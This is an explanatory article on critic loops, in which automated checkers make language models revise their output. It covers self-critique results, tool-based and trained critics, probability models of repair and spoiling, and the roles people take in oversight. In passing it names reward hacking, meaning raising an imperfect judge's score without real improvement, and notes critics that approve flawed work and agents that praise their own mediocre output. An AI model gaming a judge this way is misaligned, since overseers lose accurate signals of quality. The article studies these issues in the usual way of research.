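# Automated critics that make language models revise their work, and the place of human oversight

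## The parts of a critic loop

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, produces text or code from a written request. In a critic loop, an automated checker reports faults in the output, the model writes a new version with that report added to its instructions, and the cycle repeats until some condition ends it. Developers use such loops to repair code, design web pages and check the citations in research briefs. Some products run the loop unattended and show a person the result. Others pause at each fault until someone presses a button to send it back for repair, which is called a one-click fix. Both kinds involve a person in the process, but that person may not be overseeing it.

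The generator is the model that writes and revises, and the critic is whatever checks its output. The critic can be a second language model, a software test, a fixed rule such as a word limit, or a simulator that runs the output and records what happens. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) compares the language model to a patient, a critic model to a doctor and a "refine model" to the treatment. Most critic loops have no separate refine model, and the generator does the revising.

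Critics differ in how much they report. Pan and colleagues distinguish feedback given as a single number from feedback in ordinary language. A program can easily act on a number, but the generator can't tell much from it about what to change. Structured feedback has some of the advantages of both. It reports each finding in fixed fields, typically the problem, its location, its severity and a suggested fix, so software can count and sort the findings and the generator still gets an instruction it can follow.

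### A product summary in two rounds

Suppose a shop wants a 100-word summary of a cordless lamp. The generator works from an old advertisement and returns 120 words, including a claim that the battery lasts 40 hours. The critic combines a program that counts words with a second language model that compares every figure with the manufacturer's specification sheet, which the generator never received. The sheet lists a battery life of 14 hours. The critic's reports on this draft and the next one might look like this.

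| Field | Round 1, finding A | Round 1, finding B | Round 2, only finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Battery life given as 40 hours; the sheet gives 14 | 120 words; the target is 100 | 104 words; the target is 100 |
| Place | Third sentence | Whole text | Whole text |
| Severity | High | Medium | Low |
| Suggested remedy | Replace "40 hours" with "14 hours" | Cut 20 words | Cut 4 words |

In the first round the generator corrects the figure but cuts only 16 words, so the second report still has one finding. In the second round the generator cuts the remaining four words. The critic checks again and returns a clean report, one that lists no problems, and the loop ends. The condition that ends the loop is called the stopping rule, and here it might be "stop at a clean report or after five rounds, whichever comes first".

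Language models commonly need a second attempt to meet a word count. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models a similar task in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*. Their critic was a deterministic program that reported the current word count, the target, the number of words to add or cut, and any missing required terms. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model and the best of the 19, met every condition in 5.2 per cent of its first drafts, in 63 per cent of cases after two revisions and in 99.6 per cent after eight, the maximum allowed.

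Jiang and colleagues also write the loop down in two lines, which fit almost any critic loop:

(Jₜ, vₜ) = V(x, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ ∼ π(· | x, yₜ, vₜ, hₜ)

Here x is the task and yₜ is the draft after t revisions. The critic V returns a verdict Jₜ and a list of violations vₜ. The generator π produces the next draft from the task, the current draft, the list, and hₜ, any earlier drafts and reports the system has kept. The sign ∼ means that the next draft is sampled from a range of possible drafts, so the same report can lead to different revisions on different runs. The verdict J is the product of the individual checks, each worth 0 or 1. A lamp summary with the right figure and 101 words therefore gets the same verdict, 0, as one with the wrong figure and 120 words. Only the list of violations shows that the first is nearly finished.

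The two findings in round 1 also rest on different kinds of evidence. A critic can count the words using only the summary, but it needs the specification sheet to tell that 40 hours is wrong. A critic that uses information the generator lacks, such as a reference document, test results or a simulated run, is an external critic. In self-critique, the model that wrote the output criticizes it without any outside information. Researchers disagree about how often self-critique works.

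A critic loop can end for reasons that have little to do with quality. *Define outcomes*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, lists the results that an evaluation can return. Only "satisfied" means that the output met the criteria, and it ends the work. A result of "needs_revision" starts another cycle, "max_iterations_reached" allows one closing turn with no further evaluation, and "failed" covers cases such as criteria that do not apply to the work at all. An interruption of the session also ends an evaluation.

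Other rules stop the loop when the answer stops changing. In *N-CRITICS*, Mousavi, Luna Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) used several language models as critics of one generator and chose a stopping rule to suit each task. For cleaning up offensive text, the loop stopped once a toxicity score fell below 10 per cent, or after four rounds. For correcting factual answers, it stopped after three rounds, or earlier if the answer stayed the same through two successive corrections, though an unchanged answer can still be wrong.

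### Self-Refine

The early standard form of the loop is *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which used a single language model for every role, with three different prompts and no additional training. The procedure runs as follows.

1. The model receives the task and writes a first draft.
2. The same model receives the task, the draft and a prompt that asks for feedback, and it writes a criticism.
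3. The program applies the stopping rule, which is either a fixed number of rounds or a signal inside the feedback, such as a score that is high enough.
4. If the rule does not end the loop, the model receives the task together with all earlier drafts and criticisms, writes a new draft, and the procedure returns to step 2.
5. When the loop ends, the latest draft is the output.

Madaan and colleagues capped the loop at four rounds in their experiments. Their prompts contained worked examples of feedback that was both actionable, meaning it included a concrete change likely to improve the output, and specific, meaning it identified the phrases that needed changing. In one of their illustrations, a short program adds up the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The feedback is that the program's loop is slow and the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better, and the next draft uses the formula.

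Specific feedback led to higher scores than generic feedback or none. When asked to reverse the sentiment of a review, the model scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback, and zero when it revised repeatedly without feedback. When the task was to make code run faster, the scores were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 respectively. Most of the gain came from the first revision. Averaged over three models, the code score rose from 22.0 to 27.0 after one revision and to 28.8 after three.

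Across seven tasks, with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, Self-Refine improved results by about 20 percentage points on average, but the gains varied widely. The preference score for GPT-4's dialogue replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6, while its score on mathematics problems rose only from 92.9 to 93.1. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failures by hand and traced 33 per cent to feedback that misidentified where the error was and 61 per cent to feedback that proposed the wrong repair. In the remaining 6 per cent, the model received good feedback but carried it out badly.

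The averages should be discounted somewhat. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* that Self-Refine used weak prompts for its first drafts, which left more room for improvement. The models are also several generations old. Newer systems still use the same cycle, but they often give the criticism to a separate component with its own tools. For example, Nowicki and Bhat (2026) describe in *Outcomes* a loop in which one agent drafts a research brief with citations and a separate grader opens every link and checks every quotation.

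### Techniques that resemble a critic loop

A system can ask a model the same question eight times and take the most common answer, or have a scoring program choose the best one. Kamoi and colleagues do not count either method as self-correction, because neither changes any of the answers. Both methods also depend on the model producing a correct answer reasonably often. *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) found that new samples from small models mostly repeat old ones. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, two samples contained about 1.2 distinct lines of reasoning on average, and 32 samples contained only about 2.5. The paper's own method combines sampling with revision by drawing eight solutions, putting each through four cycles of criticism and correction, and then taking a vote.

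Training a model on AI feedback also uses an automated critic, but in that case the critic's scores change the model itself. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a training program adjusts the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, so that later outputs score higher. A critic loop changes only the text, not the parameters, so after finishing the lamp summary, the generator is as likely as before to exceed the limit on a summary of a kettle. Both practices are vulnerable to reward hacking, which means raising an imperfect judge's score without improving the quality it is meant to measure.

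Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer and may correct mistakes along the way. This revision happens within a single answer, with no separate report, and no outside rule determines whether the model revises again. Pan and colleagues describe an intermediate case, generation-time correction, in which a critic assesses individual steps while the model is still producing the answer. The critic loop is a form of what they call post-hoc correction, which is applied to a completed output.

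Grading finished outputs is the easiest of these to mistake for a critic loop, since the same model can do both jobs. Madaan and colleagues used GPT-4 inside the loop to criticise outputs so that they could be revised. They also used it outside the loop, in place of human readers, to compare finished outputs; these grades were reported as results and did not change the text. They reported that GPT-4's preferences matched those of human readers fairly well (82, 71 and 68 per cent on three tasks).

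### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how accurate a critic is. Suppose a batch of lamp summaries contains 10 real errors and the critic files 8 reports, of which 6 identify real errors and 2 flag sentences with nothing wrong in them. Recall is the share of real errors that the critic reports, here 6 out of 10, or 60 per cent. Precision is the share of its reports that identify real errors, here 6 out of 8, or 75 per cent.

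A critic can raise its recall by accepting lower precision, or the reverse. If it objected to every sentence, its recall would be perfect but its precision would be very low, and the generator would mostly rewrite sound text. If it reported only the most blatant mistakes, nearly all its reports would be right, but it would miss many errors. Missed errors are also harder to find than false alarms. Anyone who reads the reports can discover the two false alarms, but not the four missed errors, because no report mentions them.

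### Where a person can stand

Someone will find those four errors only by looking for them another way. Verification is a person's own check of whether an output is right, such as looking up the battery life in the specification sheet. Human oversight is the broader ability to notice that a system is going wrong and to change what happens. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's verdict and to search less for evidence against it.

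People fill four roles around a critic loop, and one person may fill several. The fact that someone fills a role does not show how useful that role is as oversight.

The first part of a critic loop is writing the criteria. In 2026 an engineer at Anthropic described a loop for designing web pages. The engineer wrote four criteria and gave them to both the generator and the critic: design quality, originality, craft and functionality. The first two had more weight because the model already did well on the others. The wording of the criteria also affected the pages. A phrase about the best designs being "museum quality" made the pages look more alike.

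A person who approves each fix is inside the loop. GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, has a coding agent that can work this way (GitHub, 2025). A programmer can ask the agent to alter an existing pull request, which is a proposed change to shared code that someone normally reviews before merging. The agent puts its alterations into a second pull request, and the original does not change until the programmer accepts them by merging.

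A person may instead review only the final output. GitHub's agent can also work this way. According to GitHub, the agent runs an automated review of its own changes and revises them before it opens a pull request, so one cycle of criticism is complete before the person reviews the work. In its documentation, GitHub tells the reviewer to check the work thoroughly before merging it.

In the remaining position, a person audits samples by checking some of the loop's past work, or some of the critic's records, by hand. The Anthropic engineer did something close to this with a critic that tested software. The engineer read the critic's logs, looked for cases where its judgement differed from their own, and rewrote its instructions to correct them. In the early logs, the critic had identified real faults, judged them minor, and approved the work anyway. The grading seemed reasonable only after several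 rounds of revision.

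## Where the critic's verdict comes from

A critic's reliability depends on what its verdict is based on. The verdict can come from the generator rereading its own answer, a second model reading it under separate instructions, a tool that runs the answer or looks something up, or a model trained specifically to criticise. Systems often combine these sources, for example by giving a second model a web browser.

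### The same model reads its answer again

Self-critique is easy to set up, since it needs only another prompt. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested it on reasoning problems. The model answered, reviewed its answer for problems, then answered again with the review in its prompt. Earlier papers had reported large gains from this procedure, and Huang and colleagues traced the gains to the stopping rule. The earlier programs checked each answer against the answer key and stopped once it was right, so the model could never change a correct answer to a wrong one. The table gives accuracy in per cent with the key and without it.

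| Model and test | First answer | Loop with answer key | No key, one round | No key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Each GPT-4 figure comes from 200 questions, so the fall from 95.5 to 91.5 amounts to eight questions. The GPT-3.5 figures come from the full tests, with more than 1,200 questions each. The multiple-choice format probably contributed to GPT-3.5's sharp drop on common-sense questions. The wrong options often look relevant, and a request to find problems can push the model towards one of them. On the mathematics test, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three times in four. The answers it changed went from right to wrong more often than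 from wrong to right. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

Huang and colleagues also tried Self-Refine on one of its constrained writing tasks with a stronger first prompt that included the requirements. The model scored 81.8 without revision, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding a mistake separately from repairing it. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2, a Google model, had written for five tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, and labelled the first wrong step, if any, in each. GPT-4, the best of the five models they tested, identified that step or correctly reported that there was no mistake in only 52.87 per cent of cases. Human annotators with no special expertise agreed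 almost perfectly about where the mistakes were.

To repair the faulty solutions, Tyen and colleagues cut each one off just before the labelled mistake and had PaLM 2 write a different step and continue from there. This corrected between 18 and 44 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5 to 22 per cent when they cut the solution at a random step. It also made up to 11 per cent of the right answers wrong, though that figure is based on a few dozen solutions per task. Because the model retried from the right place without reading a criticism, the experiment shows the value of knowing where an error is but provides less evidence about how well a model follows advice.

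### Self-critique on newer models

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, have improved little when reviewing their own work on open-ended problems. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and the humanities, and graded each answer against a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions. The models had five turns and were not told which checklist items they had missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 31 per cent, gained 1.8 points, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When told exactly which items they had failed, many of the same models came close to a perfect score, so the main obstacle was still identifying what needed fixing.

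Results are much better when a model can test its answer against explicit rules. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) used a logic problem called SAT in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. The solver must choose true or false for each variable to make a long formula true. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the formula clause by clause. After one self-review, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6 to 93.6 per cent, DeepSeek V3.1's from 78.6 to 92.7, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97 to 100. No model changed more than 2.1 per cent of its answers from right to wrong.

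The same procedure did little for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Revision corrected 10.6 per cent of all its answers but changed another 9.3 per cent from right to wrong, so accuracy rose from 34.2 to 35.4 per cent. Stav and colleagues also had two other language models rate how easily answers could be checked on each sub-task of a broader reasoning benchmark. The average gain from self-critique tended to be larger on sub-tasks whose answers were rated easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65).

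Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models whose parameters are public. A second pass lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, in 10 of 28 on school mathematics and in 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. Zhang breaks the net effect into two rates:

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

If A is the share of first answers that are right, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of right answers that it spoils, then revision changes accuracy by (1 − A)R − AH. One reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, got about 79.5 per cent of the mathematics problems right at first. It then repaired 48.1 per cent of its wrong answers and spoiled 4.2 per cent of its right ones, for a gain of 6.5 points. The gain falls to zero when A equals R / (R + H), which is about 92 per cent for these rates.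 A model with the same R and H but a higher first-draft accuracy than that would lose by revising, because it would have so many right answers to spoil. Zhang's runs used different prompts and length limits for different models, so they are a poor basis for ranking the models, but the arithmetic holds for all of them.

Since 2023, self-critique has become useful for problems with explicit rules, and the strongest models no longer collapse as GPT-3.5 did on common-sense questions. On other problems it brings small gains and sometimes losses. One likely reason is that reasoning models already review their work while they answer, which leaves less for a forced second review to find. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched model outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96 per cent of answers from the Qwen3 family and 73 per cent from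 the DeepSeek family, but in only 1 to 2 per cent from two older families. Newer models have overtaken Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest in these tests, and may behave differently.

### A second model with its own instructions

Lu and colleagues also compared 37 models as judges of one another's answers. They measured verifier gain, the share of correct answers among those the judge accepts minus the share of correct answers overall. If a generator is right 60 per cent of the time and 75 per cent of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 points. Among the newer reasoning models, gains were smallest when a model judged its own answers, larger when it judged a model from the same family, and largest when it judged a model from a different family. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if they or a model from the same family had written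 it. So a stronger generator does not remove the need for a critic from a different family. The experiment tested only verdicts of correct or incorrect, and a judge that did well in it might still give poor advice.

Having copies of one model criticise one another can work less well than taking a vote among its independent answers. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another for two rounds, using nine responses in all, and the group got 83.0 per cent of the mathematics problems right. Choosing the most common of nine independent answers got 88.2 per cent right.

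Moving the review to a new session can help even when the model stays the same. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) finds that critics do better in a separate session than in the one that produced the output, and attributes the difference to bias from the earlier conversation. Reviewing twice in the original session lowered precision from 26.2 to 21.0 per cent, which suggests that the model added findings without reconsidering earlier ones. In both conditions, roughly three in four reports were false alarms or would do harm if a generator acted on every report.

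The engineer at Anthropic who built the web-page loop separated the critic from the generator because agents that graded their own work praised it confidently, even when a person could see it was mediocre. The separate critic was lenient too, since it was a language model judging a language model's output. But the engineer found it much easier to make a separate critic sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

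In March 2026, the engineer described a version with three agents for building whole applications. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, and a generator built one feature at a time. The critic opened the running application in a browser and clicked through it as a user would. Before each stage, the generator and the critic agreed in writing on what would count as finished. For one level editor, this agreement had 27 criteria. If any grade fell below a fixed minimum, the stage failed and the generator received a detailed report. Before it was tuned, the critic excused real faults and tested only the obvious functions, so it missed subtler bugs.

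The engineer compared this arrangement with a single agent by asking both for a program that makes retro video games. The three-agent version cost more than 20 times as much. The game in the single agent's program did not respond to input, but the engineer could play the game in the three-agent version's program. The critic still missed small layout faults and bugs in deeply nested features, and a wall in one generated level was too high to jump. This was one comparison by one person, and the planner had also expanded the request into 16 features, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the critic.

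A later version used a newer model and moved the critic to the end of the build. It took about four hours and $124 to build a music-production program, and the critic found gaps including a record button that captured no sound. The engineer concluded that a critic is worth its cost only when the task is beyond what the generator can do reliably alone, a limit that changes with each new model.

### A tool that runs the output or looks something up

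The browser let Anthropic's critic see what happened when someone pressed the button, which it could not have learned by re-reading. *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early general procedure for this kind of checking that uses a search engine and a code interpreter, which runs code and returns the result. The procedure works as follows.

1. The model writes a first answer.
2. It writes a search query, or submits its program to the interpreter, and the system adds the result to the prompt.
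3. The same model writes a criticism of the answer with that result in view.
4. If the criticism judges the answer correct, the loop ends. Otherwise the model writes a new answer and returns to step 2, up to a fixed number of rounds.

For factual questions, the system took up to 400 characters from the first page that Google returned and allowed three corrections. Gou and colleagues also ran the procedure without the search engine, so the model had to supply its own evidence. On AmbigNQ, a set of ambiguous factual questions, ChatGPT's first answers scored 64.3 for overlap with the reference answers. Its revised answers scored 67.3 without search and 74.9 with it. On questions that require several facts, its first answers scored 42.8, and its revised answers scored 46.1 without search and 52.9 with it.

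The interpreter contributed less on school mathematics, where the model answered by writing a short program. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 72.5 to 77.0 per cent without the interpreter and to 78.2 per cent with it. On another set of word problems, an older model's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 80.7 per cent with or without the interpreter. A search result can contain the fact that an answer lacks, but an interpreter shows what a program returns, and a program that adds where it should subtract may still return a plausible number.

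The model also has to interpret the evidence, and it can do this badly. When Gou and colleagues used an answer key to restrict corrections to wrong answers, ChatGPT scored 83.9 per cent on the same school mathematics test. Its score under the normal procedure was 5.7 points lower because it changed some right answers to wrong ones, despite having the tool.

### A model trained to criticise

Training is meant to improve the judgement a critic still needs once it has the results from its tools. In 2023, Tyen and colleagues trained a small model to locate mistakes in four tasks and tested it on a fifth, holding out each of the five tasks in turn. On four of the five, it beat a much larger model that had only been given a prompt. But its best accuracy was about 38 per cent, and their simulations suggested that mistakes would have to be located with 60 to 70 per cent accuracy for repairs to do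 more good than harm on most tasks.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a critic for what happened after its advice. Their method, CTRL, starts with Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for writing code, and trains it in two stages. In the first stage the model writes criticisms with test results as hints, and then learns to produce the same criticisms without the hints. The second stage uses reinforcement learning. For each faulty or correct program, the critic writes a group of different criticisms, an unchanging generator revises the program once under each, and a test suite runs every revision. A revision earns 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. Each criticism then receives an advantage,

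Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where Rᵢ is the reward of the revision that followed criticism i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes criticisms with a positive advantage more likely. If every revision in a group passes, or every one fails, the criticisms all get an advantage of zero and the critic learns nothing from that program.

After training, the critic works without test results. It writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict, and the loop stops when the verdict is "correct". The table shows the percentage of problems solved on CodeContests, a set of hard programming-competition problems, with Qwen2.5-Coder as the generator. The generator solved 7.88 per cent on its first attempt.

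| Critic | After one revision | After five revisions |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, untrained | 8.36 | 9.21 |
| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 12.48 |
| The critic trained with CTRL | 11.76 | 16.24 |

Much of the trained critic's advantage over five rounds came from breaking fewer correct programs: its advice spoiled correct solutions to 0.85 per cent of the problems, compared with 2.42 per cent for each of the other two. The trained critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger generator, whose score rose from 20.61 to 25.45 per cent after five revisions. An untrained critic that could see the test results reached 11.76 per cent after one revision, the same as the trained critic that could not, so training roughly made up for not seeing the results. On MBPP+, a set of easier programming problems, five rounds with the trained critic added less than one point.

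Xie and colleagues also state that critics less capable than their generators typically make results worse, but their own measurements, taken before training and with test results available, give little support for this. Of the three pairings with a smaller critic, one lost 9 per cent of its first-draft performance, one stayed level and one gained 30 per cent.

CTRL depends on tests, which do not exist for essays or research reports. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tests with a judge model, which reads the instruction, the first draft, the criticism and the revision. The judge scores whether the criticism identifies a real weakness, whether the generator followed the criticism, whether that weakness improved and whether the revision still follows the instruction. It then gives an overall mark from 1 to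 10, called TAISCORE, which is used as the critic's reward.

Two comparisons led to this design. When Kim and colleagues replaced a small critic with a larger one and kept the draft and generator the same, a judge rated the criticisms better, but the revisions hardly improved on average. When they kept the criticism the same and used a larger generator, the revisions improved substantially. Criticism that reads well can be too abstract for a particular generator to act on.

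One experiment measured what the criticism itself contributed by having an 8-billion-parameter generator revise the same drafts under different conditions. The drafts scored 72.33 on a writing benchmark. Revision without criticism raised the score to 73.30, and criticism meant for a different draft raised it to 72.88. The trained critic's advice on the right draft raised it to 75.11, compared with 73.82 for an untrained critic about 15 times the size. More than a third of the trained critic's gain would therefore have come from a second attempt alone.

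In the co-evolving version, the critic adapts to the current generator, then the generator learns from its own successful revisions, and this cycle runs three times. The generator's first drafts scored 76.72 after this training, compared with 75.96 when each model trained in a single stage. A critic fitted to a different, smaller generator helped less than one fitted to the generator that would use it.

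A model assigns these marks, so they are open to reward hacking. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore a sample, and it chose the same best criticism out of four for 89.5 per cent of the prompts. Two models can share biases that readers don't have, so the human test is more reassuring, though it was small. Three students compared outputs for 50 prompts. The majority preferred the version trained with TAISCORE to the one that learned from the larger, untrained critic in 35 cases, with 7 losses and 7 ties.

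### Is checking easier than producing?

A common argument for critic loops is that checking work is easier than producing it, so a critic can be trusted even when it is no more capable than the generator. This argument depends on four premises.

1. Recognising a right output takes less ability than producing one.
2. The critic actually carries out the check that would recognise it.
3. The critic does not share the generator's mistakes.
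4. The things the critic checks are the things the person wants.

Premise 1 is true of SAT problems, sudoku and word limits, and of factual claims when the critic has the source. It is false when the critic lacks the source, because judging the lamp's battery claim then takes the same knowledge as getting it right in the first place. Essays fall in between. A false sentence may be easy to spot, but noticing that a legal argument is missing requires a good idea of what the full answer would contain, and the models in Lee and colleagues' test did badly at this.

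An easy check is useless if the critic gets it wrong. It is easy to see that a word is missing from an alphabetical list, yet GPT-4 located the first mistake in at most 44 per cent of Tyen and colleagues' word-sorting solutions. Newer models are better at such checks but not dependable. Mistral Large, the weakest of the models that Stav and colleagues tested on SAT, still had 35 per cent of its answers wrong after its second look. Premise 2 is most secure when ordinary software does the checking, because a correctly written word counter does not skip a line or reverse a correct finding.

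Premise 3 is weakest when a model critiques its own work, whatever the task. Results from Lu and colleagues suggest it is still doubtful when the critic and generator are different models from the same family. A critic from another family is a better choice. A test suite or a search engine is better still, provided the generator didn't write the tests with the same misunderstanding that shaped its answer.

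Premise 4 depends on how completely someone can write down the requirement. A SAT formula is the whole requirement, so a program can determine whether a solution meets it. Software tests cover only the cases that someone thought of, and criteria for a good design are one person's approximation. For music, the critic in Anthropic's arrangement could report that the record button did nothing, but it could not judge whether a song sounded good, the criterion that mattered most, because Claude cannot hear.

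## What the model does with the feedback

Even when a critic identifies a real error, the next draft can still be wrong. The generator may leave the error in place, or remove it but damage a sentence that was correct. Revision therefore has its own failure rate, and a short calculation shows how much that rate matters when revision is repeated.

### Two probabilities

Suppose a share p of the drafts are right before a round of revision. Let k be the chance that a right draft stays right, and f the chance that the round repairs a wrong one. After the round, the share of right drafts is

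p·k + (1 − p)·f

Take 100 drafts, 60 of them right, with k = 0.95 and f = 0.30. The round preserves 57 of the right drafts and repairs 12 of the 40 wrong ones, which makes 69. Later rounds gain less, because there are more right drafts to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair. The share stops changing when the losses, p(1 − k), equal the repairs, (1 − p)f. Solving for p gives

p = f / (1 − k + f)

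which is 0.30 / 0.35, or about 0.86. With k = 0.90 and f = 0.10, the first round spoils six drafts and repairs four, so the share falls to 0.58, and further rounds take it down towards 0.50.

The limit does not depend on the accuracy of the first drafts. With k = 0.95 and f = 0.30, accuracy that started at 95 per cent would fall to about 92 per cent after one round and continue falling towards 86 per cent. The limit is also the break-even accuracy that Zhang's formula gives for a single revision, because k equals 1 − H and f equals R.

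Yang, Zhang and colleagues published this model in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), using two measures they had defined in *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). They measured k and f in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, for eight language models and eight sets of questions. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. In *Correction and Corruption* (2026), Reitich applies the same accounting to any step that changes an answer, and notes that Liu and Meng defined the same two rates independently.

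In this model, k and f stay the same in every round and earlier drafts have no effect. That was reasonable for the tests by Yang and colleagues, where the program asked the question again and showed the language model only its latest answer. In other loops f may well fall, because the errors left after two rounds are the ones those rounds failed to repair. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for a difference between language models. Calculation slips made up 62 per cent of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22 per cent of those of a stronger DeepSeek model, which gained little after its first round of revision.

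The two numbers also depend on the whole set-up, not just the model. Reitich had one small model solve 500 arithmetic problems, then solve them again with another model's worked solutions in its prompt. With solutions from Mistral, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 wrong answers but changed 114 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 per cent. With the roles reversed, Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6 to 85.2 per cent.

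### A sound stopping signal

If the critic returns a clean report whenever a draft is right, and only then, the loop ends as soon as the draft is right. No later round can spoil it, so k is 1 and the limit becomes f / f, or 100 per cent, for any f above zero. The table gives the percentage of right drafts in the two examples, with and without such a signal.

| Rounds | k = 0.95, f = 0.30 | k = 1, f = 0.30 | k = 0.90, f = 0.10 | k = 1, f = 0.10 |
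|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 69 | 72 | 58 | 64 |
| 2 | 75 | 80 | 56 | 68 |
| 3 | 79 | 86 | 55 | 71 |
| 5 | 83 | 93 | 53 | 76 |
| Limit | 86 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

The answer key in the experiments by Huang and colleagues was a signal of this kind. Reitich calculates its effect on GPT-4's answers to the 200 mathematics problems. With the key, the program never revised a right answer, so the two-percentage-point gain must have come from correcting exactly four wrong ones. The score fell by eight questions without the key, which means the model changed at least 8 and at most 17 right answers to wrong ones.

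Running a program can show whether it needs more revision. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) tested small coding models and found that forced revision did more harm than good. One pair of models lost a net 6, 7 and 22 correct programs in three successive rounds. But when the loop stopped at each program's first success, extra rounds increased the number of programs solved. The generator's own judgment is a poor substitute for running the code. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), the models decided for themselves when an answer was good enough, and over several rounds they spoiled more right answers than they fixed wrong ones.

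A real critic falls somewhere between these cases. If it reports 60 per cent of the wrong drafts and the generator repairs half of those, f is 0.30. If it also objects to 10 per cent of the right drafts and the generator spoils half of those, k is 0.95. A perfect critic would raise k to 1 but f only to 0.50, because the generator would still fail to repair half of the wrong drafts. An experiment can measure how much of the problem is due to the generator by using a perfect critic.

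### Perfect feedback on narrow tasks

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang et al., September 2026), the source of the earlier word-count figures, does this. Its critics are programs that apply fixed rules and report every remaining violation, and the same rules determine whether the draft succeeds. The loop stops at the first draft with no violations, so k is 1 by design.

The test covered three kinds of task, with 480 cases of each. The exact-length tasks set a word count between 10 and 500 and named three to five words or phrases that the text had to contain. The lexical tasks required particular words, sometimes at a given position or at the end of a sentence. The compositional tasks fixed the number of sentences and either banned certain words or limited the length of each sentence. Each of the 19 models wrote its own first draft and could revise it up to eight times. The table gives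 the percentage of cases in which each of seven of these models succeeded.

| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2 | 82.3 | 99.8 | 92.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0 | 65.4 | 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0 | 40.2 | 97.9 | 56.0 |
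| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 | 17.4 |

Mean success ranged from 17.4 to 99.8 per cent across the 19 models, and model size explains only part of the spread. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, did better on average than both Qwen3 32B, which has four times as many parameters, and the much newer Qwen3.7 Plus.

f was far from constant across rounds. On the exact-length tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol repaired about 29 per cent of its failing drafts in the first revision and about 75 per cent of those still failing in the fourth. Qwen3 14B repaired fewer than 5 per cent in every round. In the two-probability model, a sound stopping signal leads to 100 per cent success because every wrong draft keeps the same chance of repair. That condition did not hold for Qwen3 14B, whose repair rate fell to zero in the eighth round.

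A low score might reflect a bad first draft rather than poor revision, so Jiang and colleagues had different models revise the same drafts for 240 of the exact-length cases. Llama 3.1 8B successfully revised 76.2 per cent of its own drafts. Gemma 2 9B succeeded with 33.8 per cent of those drafts, Qwen3 14B with 17.1 per cent and GLM-4 9B with 12.9 per cent. Llama also led when it revised the other models' drafts, and its advantage across the six comparisons ranged from 42.5 to 77.1 percentage points. The models therefore differ in their ability to revise as well as in the quality of their first drafts.

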